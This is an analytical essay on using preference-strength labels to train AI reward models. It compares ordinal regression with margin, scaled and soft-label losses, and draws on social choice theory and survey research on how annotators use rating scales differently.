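Ordinal regression does best in three of the six rows, the scaled loss in both Mistral rows, and soft labels in one of the Zephyr rows. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark with easy, normal and hard comparisons, symmetric ordinal regression had the highest total in four of the six settings. The margin loss scored highest with Mistral on HelpSteer3, by 62.0 to 60.1. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the all-threshold version scored 65.8 and the margin loss 65.7, compared with 65.1 for the symmetric version.

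Averaged over the six settings, symmetric ordinal regression scores 78.5 on RewardBench, against 76.8 for the scaled loss, the best older method on that benchmark. On RM-Bench it scores 63.8, against 62.8 for the margin loss. These leads are modest, and the score in each setting comes from a single training run with the same random seed. In a separate test, described below, Afsharrad and colleagues retrained one of their models on altered labels, and its RewardBench score varied between 80.8 and 84.6. They regard those differences as too small to mean anything. By the same standard, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that ordinal regression is better.

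Afsharrad and colleagues also compared ordinal regression with the ordinary loss for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors and the ordinary model made 433, which is a large difference, though again from one pair of training runs. They report an even larger improvement in the severity of errors. When the ordinary model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model.

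That second comparison is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards are in different units. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, and the ordinary loss has no comparable constraint. Bradley-Terry rewards can spread very widely, and NVIDIA's best model gave RewardBench responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.65. Halving every reward would halve the size of a model's errors without correcting any of them. A fair comparison would first put both models on the same scale, for example by dividing each model's errors by its typical reward gap.

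A more direct test of gap size is whether a reward model can predict the strength label. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the three older losses. The margin model predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time, the soft-label model 12.9% and the scaled model 10.9%. Picking one of the seven labels at random would be right 14.3% of the time, so the ordinal model was compared with baselines that had almost no ability to predict strength. The ordinal model predicted the exact label 60.2% of the time on its own training data, about twice its test rate, so it had memorised a good deal.

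### The label-shift test

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how wrong grades affect the ordinal model by training it on HelpSteer2 with between 25% and 100% of the labels moved by one grade. With every label moved, the RewardBench average went from 84.3 to 84.6 and the RM-Bench score from 65.4 to 64.7. They describe the altered labels as a model of annotators who consistently apply incorrect thresholds, and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb such systematic biases.

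This result is less reassuring than it sounds about annotators who use the labels differently, because the altered labels do not have the pattern that the description suggests. For each altered comparison, a coin flip decides whether the label moves one step up or down the scale from −3 to 3. A label of 2 becomes 3 or 1 with equal probability, and a label at either end moves inwards or stays where it is. These random changes do not make any annotator consistently generous or strict, and they mostly cancel out, so there is little systematic bias for the thresholds to absorb.

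The test is also easy because the labels shift by only one grade, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure only whether the reward model gets the direction of a preference right. The ordinal model predicted strength on unaltered validation labels about equally well at every level of alteration, but this would also be expected if the errors cancel.

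When Afsharrad and colleagues instead replaced labels with random ones, which can reverse a preference, the RewardBench average fell much further, to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 with half and 53.2 with all of them (chance is 50).

The test therefore doesn't cover shifts that differ between annotators. Testing for them would mean moving all of some annotators' labels towards the stronger grades and all of other annotators' labels towards the weaker ones. Learned thresholds could absorb a shift that everyone shared, because lowering the thresholds would make up for annotators who all use strong labels too readily. But Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds for all annotators. If half of the annotators were generous and half were strict, the shared thresholds would fall in between and be wrong for both groups.

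### Reading strength as agreement

Some researchers instead treat strength labels as estimates of how many people would prefer a response. Liu, Pan and colleagues proposed telling annotators to use the labels this way. They train with the same formula used for soft labels, but justify it by assuming that the labels, once converted to numbers, average out to the true share of people who prefer the first response.

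Under that assumption, strength labels do not change what the reward model would learn from unlimited data. The loss is linear in the target, so its average depends only on the average target. Suppose the true share is 80%. With plain choices, 80% of labels are 1 and 20% are 0, which averages 0.8. If annotators can also declare a tie, 60% might choose the first response (1) and 40% might declare a tie (0.5), which also averages 0.8. The fitted reward gap is 1.39 in both cases.

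Finer labels help because they are less noisy. In the example, the variance of a single label is 0.16 with plain choices and 0.06 when ties are available, so about 100 labels with ties would estimate the share as precisely as 267 plain choices. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model overfits.

Their experiments support the theory but do not test the assumption, because no human gave any of the strength labels. They used a strong reward model, trained on a dataset of 80,000 plain choices, to estimate the probability that people would prefer each response in that dataset. They then sampled labels from those probabilities in a way that guarantees the assumption holds. Over five training runs, a small Llama model averaged 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on plain choices, 80.2% with three possible labels, 81.0% with five,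 and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% with plain choices to 85.8% with five labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset barely changed.

Developers also choose the numbers for the intermediate labels. In the suggested instructions for annotators, "slightly better" stands for 0.75, which implies a reward gap of 1.10. The corresponding target in the experiments was 0.8, which implies a gap of 1.39.

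Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use agreement to set a margin. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judge each training pair ten times and measured how far the votes were from an even split:

margin = |votes for the first response − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 if all ten votes go one way, 0.4 if they split 7 to 3, and 0 if they split evenly. This is meant to keep the reward gap large where people would agree and small where they would not. The 0 to 1 range is based on Meta's experiments with margin sizes.

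The method was tested on 150 pairs, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of 10 would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on pairs from datasets that the model had trained on, and from 0.38 to 0.49 on pairs from two other datasets. The improvement was mostly on prompts with several acceptable answers, where the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The result is encouraging but far from established, because the two other datasets supplied only 50 pairs, which gives each of their correlations a standard error of about 0.1, and because the method lowered the correlation on two of the six datasets.

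Padmakumar and colleagues describe their margin as a cardinal measure of how strongly the group as a whole prefers a response. It measures how lopsided a vote would be. The margin is 1 if everyone mildly prefers the response without a typo, and 0 if people are strongly but evenly divided over how to answer a grieving user.

Other methods take strength from reward models instead of people. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes a margin that adjusts to the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the average gap across their ten reward models as a margin. This gap carries information about which labels are right. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gaps, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the smallest. But all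 ten are pooled reward models trained on the same plain choices, so a large gap means that the choices were consistent and easy to learn. It includes no annotator's report of how much better a response was.

### The same numbers for everyone

In each of these losses, the number assigned to a comparison does not depend on who judged it. In the margin and scaled losses, "much better" counts as 3 for every annotator. The soft target is likewise 0.95 for every annotator's strongest grade, and 0.75 for every "slightly better" in Liu, Pan and colleagues' version. Margins based on votes or reward models are set for each pair without using the annotators' own grades.

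Ordinal regression could most easily account for differences between annotators, because its thresholds are meant to describe how people choose labels. Giving each annotator separate thresholds would add only one index to the formula. But it would require knowing who gave each label, and NVIDIA merges several people's labels into one for each pair. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore estimate a single set of thresholds for all the annotators in each dataset, so a "much better" counts the same whether the annotator gives that label to half of all pairs or has given it only twice.

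## What strength labels reveal across annotators

A reward model with separate thresholds for each annotator could account for Ana choosing "significantly better" more readily than Ben. But she might choose it more readily because she uses strong words more freely, or because she cares more about the answers. Collecting more labels from each of them would not show which explanation is right.

### Three unknowns for each annotator

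Suppose Ana and Ben grade pairs of responses by picking the better one and marking it "slightly better" or "significantly better". They cannot declare a tie. Three unknown quantities determine how an annotator labels a pair: the gap d (how much more the first response is worth to them than the second), their noise scale τ, and their threshold t for "significantly better".

As in ordinal regression, the felt difference is d plus random noise, and the label depends on whether it exceeds zero and t. With noise of size τ instead of 1, this gives

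P(picks the first response) = σ(d / τ)

P(calls the first response "significantly better") = σ((d − t) / τ)

Multiplying d, τ and t by 10 leaves both probabilities unchanged, because (10d − 10t) / 10τ = (d − t) / τ. The same is true for labels in favour of the second response. So an annotator with a gap of 2, a noise scale of 1 and a threshold of 1 produces each label exactly as often as one with a gap of 20, a noise scale of 10 and a threshold of 10. The second annotator cares ten times as much, but no number of labels would reveal it. Adding more grades to the form doesn't help, because each new grade adds a threshold that can be multiplied by the same factor.

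Multiplying all rewards, thresholds and the noise by the same factor leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues hold the noise fixed, so multiplying all rewards and thresholds pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and can keep lowering the loss.

Strength labels determine the ratios between an annotator's reward gap, her threshold for "significantly better", and her noise. If Ana picks the first response 88% of the time, her gap is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2 noise units. If she calls it "significantly better" 73% of the time, her gap exceeds her threshold by ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1 noise unit. Her threshold is therefore about 1 noise unit, half the size of her gap.

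These ratios make strength labels useful within one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people would choose the better response almost 100% of the time both when the other has an obvious spelling error and when it gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance. Strength labels can separate them if the annotator's threshold stays the same from pair to pair:

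| Pair | Ana's gap | Ana's noise scale on this pair | Ana's threshold | Picks the better response | Says "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 10 | 2 | 1 | 99.3% | 98.9% |

In this made-up case, Ana spots the spelling error so reliably that her choices make it look as important as the medical error. Her strength labels show that the spelling gap is half her threshold and the medical gap is ten times her threshold, so the medical error matters twenty times as much to her. Estimating that ratio from real data would take many labels on each pair, but even a single label on each would probably rank the two errors correctly.

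### Two possible units

Comparing Ana with Ben requires a quantity that is the same for both. If all annotators share a noise scale, gaps measured in noise units are comparable. Plain choices already reveal those gaps, so strength labels aren't needed for comparability, though they may make the estimates more precise. If all annotators instead share thresholds, "significantly better" marks the same felt difference for everyone, and the threshold can serve as the unit.

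Suppose Ana and Ben both have a gap of 2 noise units between two responses, so each picks the first response 88% of the time. Ana calls the first response "significantly better" 73% of the time and Ben does so 12% of the time, because her threshold for that label is 1 noise unit and his is 4. Each row of the table reproduces these percentages exactly.

| Assumption | Ana's gap, noise scale and threshold | Ben's gap, noise scale and threshold | Who cares more |
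|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 4 | Equal |
| Equal thresholds | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 4 | Ana, by four times |
| Neither | 2, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 20 | Ben, by five times |

If Ana's and Ben's judgments are equally noisy, they care equally, and Ben saves the strong phrase for bigger differences than Ana does. If their thresholds for the strong phrase are equal, Ana cares four times as much, but her judgments are also four times as noisy, which is why she chooses no more consistently than Ben.

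The labels show that Ana and Ben can't share both a noise scale and a threshold. If they did, their ratios of threshold to noise would match, but the ratios are 1 and 4. The labels don't show which of the two assumptions is false, and both may be.

Matching ratios wouldn't show that Ana and Ben use the words in the same way either. If Ben's threshold were also 1 noise unit, the two would use every label equally often on this pair. But Ben could still have a gap of 10, a noise scale of 5 and a threshold of 5, and so care five times as much as Ana does.

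The equal-threshold assumption can fail in more ways when a form has more grades. Suppose Ana's thresholds for "better" and "much better" are at 1 and 3 times her noise level. If Ben's are at 2 and 4 times his, they can't share thresholds, because no rescaling makes both of his match hers. If Ben's are at 2 and 6 times his, they could share thresholds, with his judgments half as noisy as hers. But he could equally well be just as noisy as she is and need twice the difference before using each label.

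Even before looking at any labels, it is doubtful that annotators share the same noise level or the same thresholds, because tiredness affects an annotator's noise and verbal habits affect their thresholds. Written instructions probably do more to make thresholds alike than to make noise levels alike.

Ordinal regression, as Afsharrad and colleagues use it, assumes that the noise scale is 1 for every annotator and that all annotators share the same thresholds. When annotators differ in their ratio of threshold to noise, the fitted strength ratio falls between the ratios that each assumption would give alone. Suppose Ana and Ben have graded different pairs, each with a gap of 2 noise units, and the model's shared threshold is halfway between theirs, at 2.5. The best-fitting gap is then about 3.4 for Ana's pairs and 1.3 for Ben's. This makes Ana's preferences appear 2.7 times as strong as Ben's,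 although the true ratio is 1 if their noise is equal and 4 if their thresholds are equal.

### A tied vote

Suppose Ana marks the first response "significantly better", Ben marks the second "slightly better", and a developer fits a pooled reward model to both labels. If the labels recorded only which response each annotator preferred, the vote would be tied and the fitted reward gap would be zero. With the numbers that developers have used for strength labels, all three of the older losses give the first response a higher reward.

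| Loss | Numbers for the two labels | Where the loss is lowest | Reward gap in Ana's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Equal votes | 0 |
| Margin | Margins of 3 and 1 | 3 − g = g + 1 | 1.0 |
| Scaled | Weights of 3 and 1 | g = ln(3 / 1) | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | Targets of 0.95 and 0.25 for the first response | g = ln(0.60 / 0.40) | 0.41 |

In idealised training with β at 1, these gaps multiply the odds of Ana's response over Ben's by 2.7 with the margin loss, 3 with the scaled loss and 1.5 with soft labels. Ordinal regression with a single shared threshold of 2.5 and no option for a tie also favours Ana's response, with a fitted gap of 1.3.

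If Ana and Ben share a threshold, favouring Ana is right, because the difference she felt was above it and the difference he felt was below it. But suppose their noise is equal, and her threshold is 1 noise unit while his is 4. Then her label means only that she felt a difference of more than 1, and his means that he felt a difference between 0 and 4, so he may well have had the stronger preference.

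Suppose Ana prefers the first response by 2 noise units and Ben prefers the second by 3. Ana's threshold for "significantly better" is 1 noise unit and Ben's is 4, so their most likely labels are "significantly better" from her and "slightly better" from him. If we assume their noise is equal, the second response has the higher total reward by 1 noise unit. If we instead assume their thresholds are equal, Ana's gap is 2 thresholds and Ben's is 0.75, so the first response has the higher total by 1.25 thresholds.

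More labels wouldn't restore the tie. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer opposite responses, each by exactly 2 noise units, and grade the same pair thousands of times. Their plain choices balance, so an ordinary pooled model learns a gap of zero. With the scaled loss, Ana's labels have an average weight of 2.56, about twice Ben's 1.24, and the fitted gap approaches 0.62 in her favour. An annotator could gain more influence over a model trained this way by always choosing the strongest label.

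### Strength without comparability

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to combine people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single social ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, place x above y whenever everybody prefers x, and rank x against y using only people's preferences between those two. It must also have no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become society's.

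Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1970, Amartya Sen studied a version of the problem that starts from a number for each option and person, as a separate reward function for each annotator would supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports his finding that these numbers do not avoid the impossibility unless they are also comparable between people.

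Without a common unit, the size of each person's reward gap between two responses adds nothing to their rankings. If Ana prefers the first response and Ben the second, we can rescale her gap to any positive number and his to any negative one, which leaves only the direction of each preference. Arrow's rule may use only preferences between the two responses being ranked, so it can use only rankings. The same thing happens with strength labels if each person's gap, noise scale and thresholds can grow together.

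One solution is to let the rule depend on other responses. For example, a developer could divide each person's rewards by the distance between their highest and lowest. Suppose Ana favours x over y by 4, and her rewards span 10. Ben favours y over x by 5, and his rewards span 5. After the division, Ana's gap is 0.4 and Ben's is 1, so y wins. If a third response is then replaced by one that Ben finds appalling, and his rewards now span 25, his gap shrinks to 0.2 and x wins, even though neither of them has changed their mind about x or y. That may be an acceptable drawback in a usable method.

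Grades may offer another way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. If people grade each option from "excellent" down to "terrible", ranking the options by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The economists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting method on this idea, and insisted that voters share a "common language" of grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 result by Michael Morreau showing that if people's thresholds for awarding grades might differ very widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

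An example with three annotators shows how much depends on the common language.

| Response | Ana's grade | Ben's grade | Carla's grade | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Excellent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| y | Good | Good | Poor | Good |

Here y wins. Now suppose Carla is a harsh grader, and her "acceptable" means what Ana calls "excellent" and her "poor" means what Ana calls "acceptable". Translating Carla's grades into Ana's vocabulary raises the median for x to "excellent" and leaves the median for y at "good", so x wins, even though Carla's order of preference is the same in both cases.

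However, Sen (1999) argues in his Nobel lecture that quite limited comparability is often enough to reach a definite decision. His example is that we can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put everyone's welfare on one exact scale.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier case, in which Ana's reward was 2.94 higher for the first response and Ben's was 0.41 higher for the second. The second response could win only if Ben's noise scale were more than 7.26 times Ana's. A developer who is confident that no annotator is more than five times as noisy as another can therefore choose the first response without knowing either noise scale. That developer couldn't choose a response if the gaps were 2 and 3 noise units in opposite directions, because a noise ratio of 1.5 is enough to reverse the result.

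### What can be learned from uncalibrated ratings

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores from people with unknown scales can carry information beyond each person's ranking. In their model, reviewers rate items such as conference papers. Each item has one true value, and each reviewer converts true values into scores with their own unknown function. The function can have any shape as long as it gives better items higher scores.

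In the simplest case, two reviewers each rate one of two items, assigned at random. Nobody has rated both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Picking the item with the higher score may do no better. If one reviewer's scores are always higher than the other's, picking the higher score selects whichever item that reviewer rated, which is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every fixed rule for reading the scores does no better than guessing in some cases.

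They get around this by adding chance to the rule. Their method picks the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = difference in scores / (1 + difference in scores)

Other increasing functions would also work for w. When the difference in scores is small, the two items are about equally likely to be chosen, and when it is large, the higher-scoring item is much more likely to be chosen.

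*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two items whose true values are 4 and 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. If the second reviewer gets the better item, it scores 8 and the worse item scores 1. The difference is 7, and the method picks correctly with probability 94%. If the first reviewer gets the better item, it scores 5 and the worse item scores 6. The worse item now scores higher, but only by 1, so the method still picks correctly with probability 25%. The average of the two probabilities is 59%.

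This works because the two assignments are linked. The better item leads by 7 in one and trails by 1 in the other, for a total lead of 6. This total equals the sum of the two reviewers' own score gaps between the better and worse items, 4 for the first reviewer and 2 for the second. It is always positive because every reviewer scores the better item higher. So if the better item trails in one assignment, it leads by more in the other, and the method gives more weight to the larger lead.

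This result is of limited use for preference data. It concerns the order of the items and does not estimate how far apart they are, so it supplies no unit. It guarantees only that the method beats a coin flip, possibly by a negligible amount. If the better item leads by 1,000.1 in one assignment and trails by 1,000 in the other, the method improves on a coin flip by less than one in ten million.

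Wang and Shah's method does worse than picking the higher score when the reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation where both reviewers reported true values exactly, the method was wrong about 38% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the method was wrong about 45% of the time, and picking the higher score was no better than guessing. Wang and Shah also prove that, given pairs of ratings from many reviewers, a version of the method recovers a full ranking more often than any method that uses only each reviewer's order, assuming every possible true ranking is equally likely.

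Strength labels don't fit the assumptions very well, because the proof requires every improvement to raise the score at least slightly. On a form with four grades, a reviewer may give the same grade to two quite different items, and the advantage over guessing can then disappear. The method also requires reviewers to be assigned at random, which a developer could arrange.

Wang and Shah assume that each item has a single true value, so reviewers differ only in their scales and ordinary noise. Sen's result, however, concerns people who may really want different things. If Ana wants a brisk reply to a grieving user and Ben wants a gentle one, there may be no true order for a method to recover, and the sum of their rewards depends on units that can't be determined from the ratings.

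### Instruments, or people whose preferences count

Whether differences between annotators' scales are errors depends on why the developer consulted the annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which developers seldom make explicit. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how a system should behave.

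When annotators extend the designers' judgments or report on facts, they resemble measuring instruments. If Ana marks a wrong answer about the South African president "significantly worse" and Ben marks it "slightly worse", at least one of them is misreporting how bad the designers would consider it. Adjusting for their scales then corrects a measurement error. Coyne notes that, under the extension model, designers have no reason to defer to an annotator they think is wrong. The same would apply to an annotator's choice of strength label.

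In this role, it is reasonable to assume that annotators share the same true gap, which would settle the example with thresholds at 1 and 4 noise units. If the gap of 2 noise units is the same true gap for Ana and Ben, they have the same noise scale, and Ben needs a difference four times as large as Ana does before he says "significantly better".

Whitfill and Slocum take a similar position when they collect numerical judgments of how much an improvement is worth. They divide each person's numbers by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. They say they are trying to optimise a single preference, the developer's, rather than combine the preferences of different people. The division makes sense for that goal, because an annotator who gives bigger numbers has no greater say over what the developer wants.

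Dividing each annotator's gaps by their standard deviation could be a serious mistake if the annotators' own preferences are supposed to count. Suppose Ana's gaps on three pairs are 8, 4 and −4, and Ben's are 2, 1 and −1. After the division, their numbers are identical. This corrects an error if Ana exaggerates. But if she is a patient asking about her own treatment and Ben is passing the time, her larger gaps may reflect how much more is at stake for her, and the division removes the information that the developer asked for.

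Coyne's distinction also affects how much agreement between annotators matters. High agreement suggests that annotators are applying the same standard, which is desirable if they are extending the designers' judgments or reporting a fact. If they represent a population with different views, Coyne argues, there is no particular reason to expect agreement. Discarding the labels that disagree most, as NVIDIA does with HelpSteer2-Preference, may remove noise in the first case but people's actual preferences in the second.

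Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. That suits strength labels, because one comparison often mixes dimensions that need different roles. For example, a reply to a grieving user may be too brisk and also give the wrong deadline for registering a death. If annotators answer a single question, a label of "significantly better" for another reply could refer to either problem. A developer can instead ask about the deadline, treating differences in strength as error, and ask about tone separately.

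Even a perfect measure of felt strength would not settle how much weight each person should get. Adding up rewards gives a preference twice the weight when someone feels it twice as strongly. One reason to be wary of this is Sen's argument that people who have long lived with deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible. A person who has never had useful help in their first language may call a much better answer in it only "slightly better", while someone used to excellent service may feel strongly about a small flaw. Both might report their feelings accurately, and the sum would still favour the person who has been better served.

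Sen suggests comparing something other than feelings, such as people's resources or what they can do with them. For annotators, this could mean asking what depends on the answer as well as how strongly they prefer it. A user whose medication dose depends on the answer would count for more than a bystander with equally strong views about the wording.

Strength labels also don't show how well off people are to begin with, because they only measure the difference between two responses. If one response is better for three people by 2 each and worse for a fourth by 5, the sum favours it by 1, whether the fourth person was already the worst served or the best. A developer might reasonably want to treat those cases differently, but the labels don't contain the information needed to do so. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels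 and differences of welfare are comparable, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

A developer might also decide to give people equal weight however strongly they feel. Coyne suggests that annotators could gain authority from being a random or representative sample of the population, and says such a group would usually settle disagreements by majority rule. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben each get one vote on the brisk and gentle replies, and they tie even if everyone knows that Ana cares four times as much.

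## How differently people use rating scales

Strength labels can supply a common unit only if annotators need about the same felt difference before they say "significantly better". Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because they also combine answers from people who may use the same words differently. Most of their findings are evidence against shared thresholds, but some apparent differences in scale use could instead come from differences of opinion, carelessness, or people seeing different items.

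### Habits that carry over between questions

A response style is a tendency to answer survey questions in a certain way regardless of their content. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, review the evidence on four main styles: agreeing with statements, disagreeing with them, choosing the middle of the scale and choosing its ends. Researchers can detect the agreeing style by counting how often someone agrees with both a statement and its opposite. They usually measure extreme responding, or choosing the ends, as the share of a person's answers at either end of the scale. *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* compared this measure with four alternatives, including the standard deviation of each person's answers, using data from 6,146 people in 36 countries, and found that it performed slightly better.

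The questions need to cover unrelated subjects. Someone who strongly agrees with ten statements about animal welfare may just care about animals. If they answer as strongly about toothpaste, it looks more like a habit of giving strong answers.

Extreme responding is the response style that matters most for strength labels. An annotator who tends to pick the ends of scales would choose "significantly better" for smaller differences than one who prefers the middle. The tendency to agree has no obvious counterpart, because a comparison of two responses contains no statement to agree with. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* also found that extreme responding varied less between two answer formats than agreeing did, which is some reason to expect it to carry over to strength labels.

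These habits persist over time. *The stability of individual response styles* (2010) found an important stable component in the response styles of people who filled out two online questionnaires a year apart, with no questions in common. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* used a German panel and estimated that, on average, 49% to 59% of the variation in people's tendencies to choose extreme answers and to agree was stable. *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2010) found that both tendencies were largely but not completely consistent within a single questionnaire. If strength labels behave the same way, last year's estimate of Ana's thresholds would still be informative but would need updating.

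Random clicking doesn't explain why some people favour the ends of the scale for years, though a lazy habit of always picking the last option could. Their opinions don't explain it well either. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a study in which scores for health consciousness and ethnocentrism had a correlation of 0.28, although there is little reason for them to be related. The correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles.

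Developers can't correct for response styles using annotators' backgrounds. In a Belgian sample, demographic variables explained between 1.4% and 8.3% of the variation, depending on the style. Findings on age and gender also conflict. On gender, some studies found more extreme answers among women, some among men, and others found no difference.

Country matters more, at least for averages. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and gave more extreme answers than people in England, France and Germany. In another study they cite, country characteristics accounted for about 63% of the variation between countries in agreeing and about 75% in extreme responding. Those percentages describe differences between national averages, and these differences could still be small compared with those between people from the same country. Researchers disagree about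 which cultures produce extreme answers. One study found more in less individualistic countries, another found more in more individualistic ones, and a third found no consistent effect.

The size of the problem is also in dispute. Van de Vijver and van Hemert report preliminary evidence that people's tendency to agree with statements has only a small, though systematic, effect on answers. Kieruj and Moors (2013) likewise found only weak evidence of this tendency in *Response style behavior*, but they found extreme responding at every scale length they tried.

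Extreme responders may still feel more strongly than other people. Asking about many subjects removes the effect of caring about one of them, but a person who feels strongly about nearly everything would still give extreme answers to nearly everything. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite evidence that people answer more extremely when a topic involves them more. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) suggests that some extreme answers reflect confidence. So if Ana gives many extreme answers, the cause could be how she uses the labels, how strongly she feels or how sure she is.

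Changing the questionnaire gives better evidence that vocabulary explains at least part of the difference in ratings, because people's feelings should stay the same. In one experiment that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, people gave fewer extreme answers when every option had a written label than when only the two ends did. In Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries, people gave more middle answers on English-language questionnaires and more extreme answers on questionnaires in their native language. People with better English also gave more extreme answers. An annotator working in a second language might therefore choose "slightly better" where a native speaker with the same feelings would choose "better".

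### People who use three numbers out of eleven

Some people simplify a rating scale by using only a few of its points. *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) examines a Canadian survey that asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Among adults who hadn't finished high school, 26% answered 10, 9.1% answered 5 and 0.88% answered 0. Among those with post-secondary education, the figures were 20%, 3.7% and 0.27%.

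In Barrington-Leigh's analysis, more education shifts answers steadily up the scale, as it should if education made people more satisfied, except that the probabilities of answering 0, 5 and 10 all fall far below the trend. It is hard to see how real differences in satisfaction would lower the probabilities of exactly those three answers. He found the same pattern when he compared fifteen-year-olds with low and high mathematics scores in a survey of 72 countries, so he attributes it to discomfort with numbers.

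Barrington-Leigh estimates that 14% of the Canadian respondents and 11% of those in an Australian survey used only the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Among British workers who rated their jobs and their pay from 1 to 7, the estimates were 28% for jobs and 31% for pay. These figures depend on a model in which everyone else uses the whole scale in a standard way. Simplifying the scale like this can have a large effect on results. In a conventional analysis of the Canadian data, finishing high school appeared to make people slightly less satisfied with life at a given income. After Barrington-Leigh allowed for the simplified scales, the estimated effect became positive.

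This behaviour distorts comparisons even within one annotator's ratings. Suppose Ana rounds her scores to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100. If her true scores for two responses are 70 and 80, she reports 50 and 100. If her true scores for another pair are 55 and 70, she reports 50 for both. The second pair has the larger true difference but the smaller reported one. The offset and stretch that Raj uses for the PRISM ratings can't correct this, because they shift or widen all of a person's scores together.

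A finer scale doesn't stop people from rounding. In data shown by Barrington-Leigh, respondents used an on-screen slider that ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and they clearly favoured whole and half numbers even though the slider's design did not favour them. He takes this as a sign that people try to report how precise their judgment is. Strength labels leave less room to round because they offer only a few options. But an annotator who used only the two ends of NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3 would label every preference "much better".

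People may also change how they use a scale as they get used to it. Barrington-Leigh cites research on a German panel whose members moved away from the endpoints over the years, and he suspects they were becoming more comfortable with the scale. If annotators do the same, a "much better" from someone's first week would indicate a weaker preference than one from their tenth.

On average, people seem to use scales more evenly than these individual cases suggest. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested in experiments whether people treat the steps of a wellbeing scale as equally large, and found only mild departures from equal spacing. They then re-ran the analyses of 73 published wellbeing papers to see how such departures could affect the results. About 20% of the estimated effects could change sign under a plausible degree of uneven spacing. The relative sizes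 of effects were much less robust. For example, the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary by a factor of ten.

That result suggests that reward models trained on strength labels would usually get the direction right, but adding up rewards requires accurate relative sizes. Kaiser and Lepinteur also set aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. If Ana spread her answers widely and Ben narrowly, each in even steps, their average would still look linear.

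### What else was in the batch

Two people with the same feelings and the same habits can still give different labels if they have seen different items. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an account of this in 1965, known as range-frequency theory, based on experiments with simple things such as the sizes of squares. According to the theory, a rating is a compromise between an item's place in the range of items seen and its rank among them:

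position on the scale = w × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × share of the other items that rank below it

The weight w is often close to one half. Suppose an annotator grades five pairs of responses and divides the scale into equal thirds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". If one pair differs in quality by 4, its label depends on the other four pairs.

| Differences in quality in the batch | Place in the range | Share ranked below | Position on the scale | Label for the difference of 4 |
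|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Much better |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 12 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 | Better |
| 0, 4, 8, 9, 12 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Slightly better |

The last two batches have the same lowest and highest values, so the change from "better" to "slightly better" comes entirely from how many small differences the annotator saw. Opinions, attention and understanding of the words are the same throughout the example.

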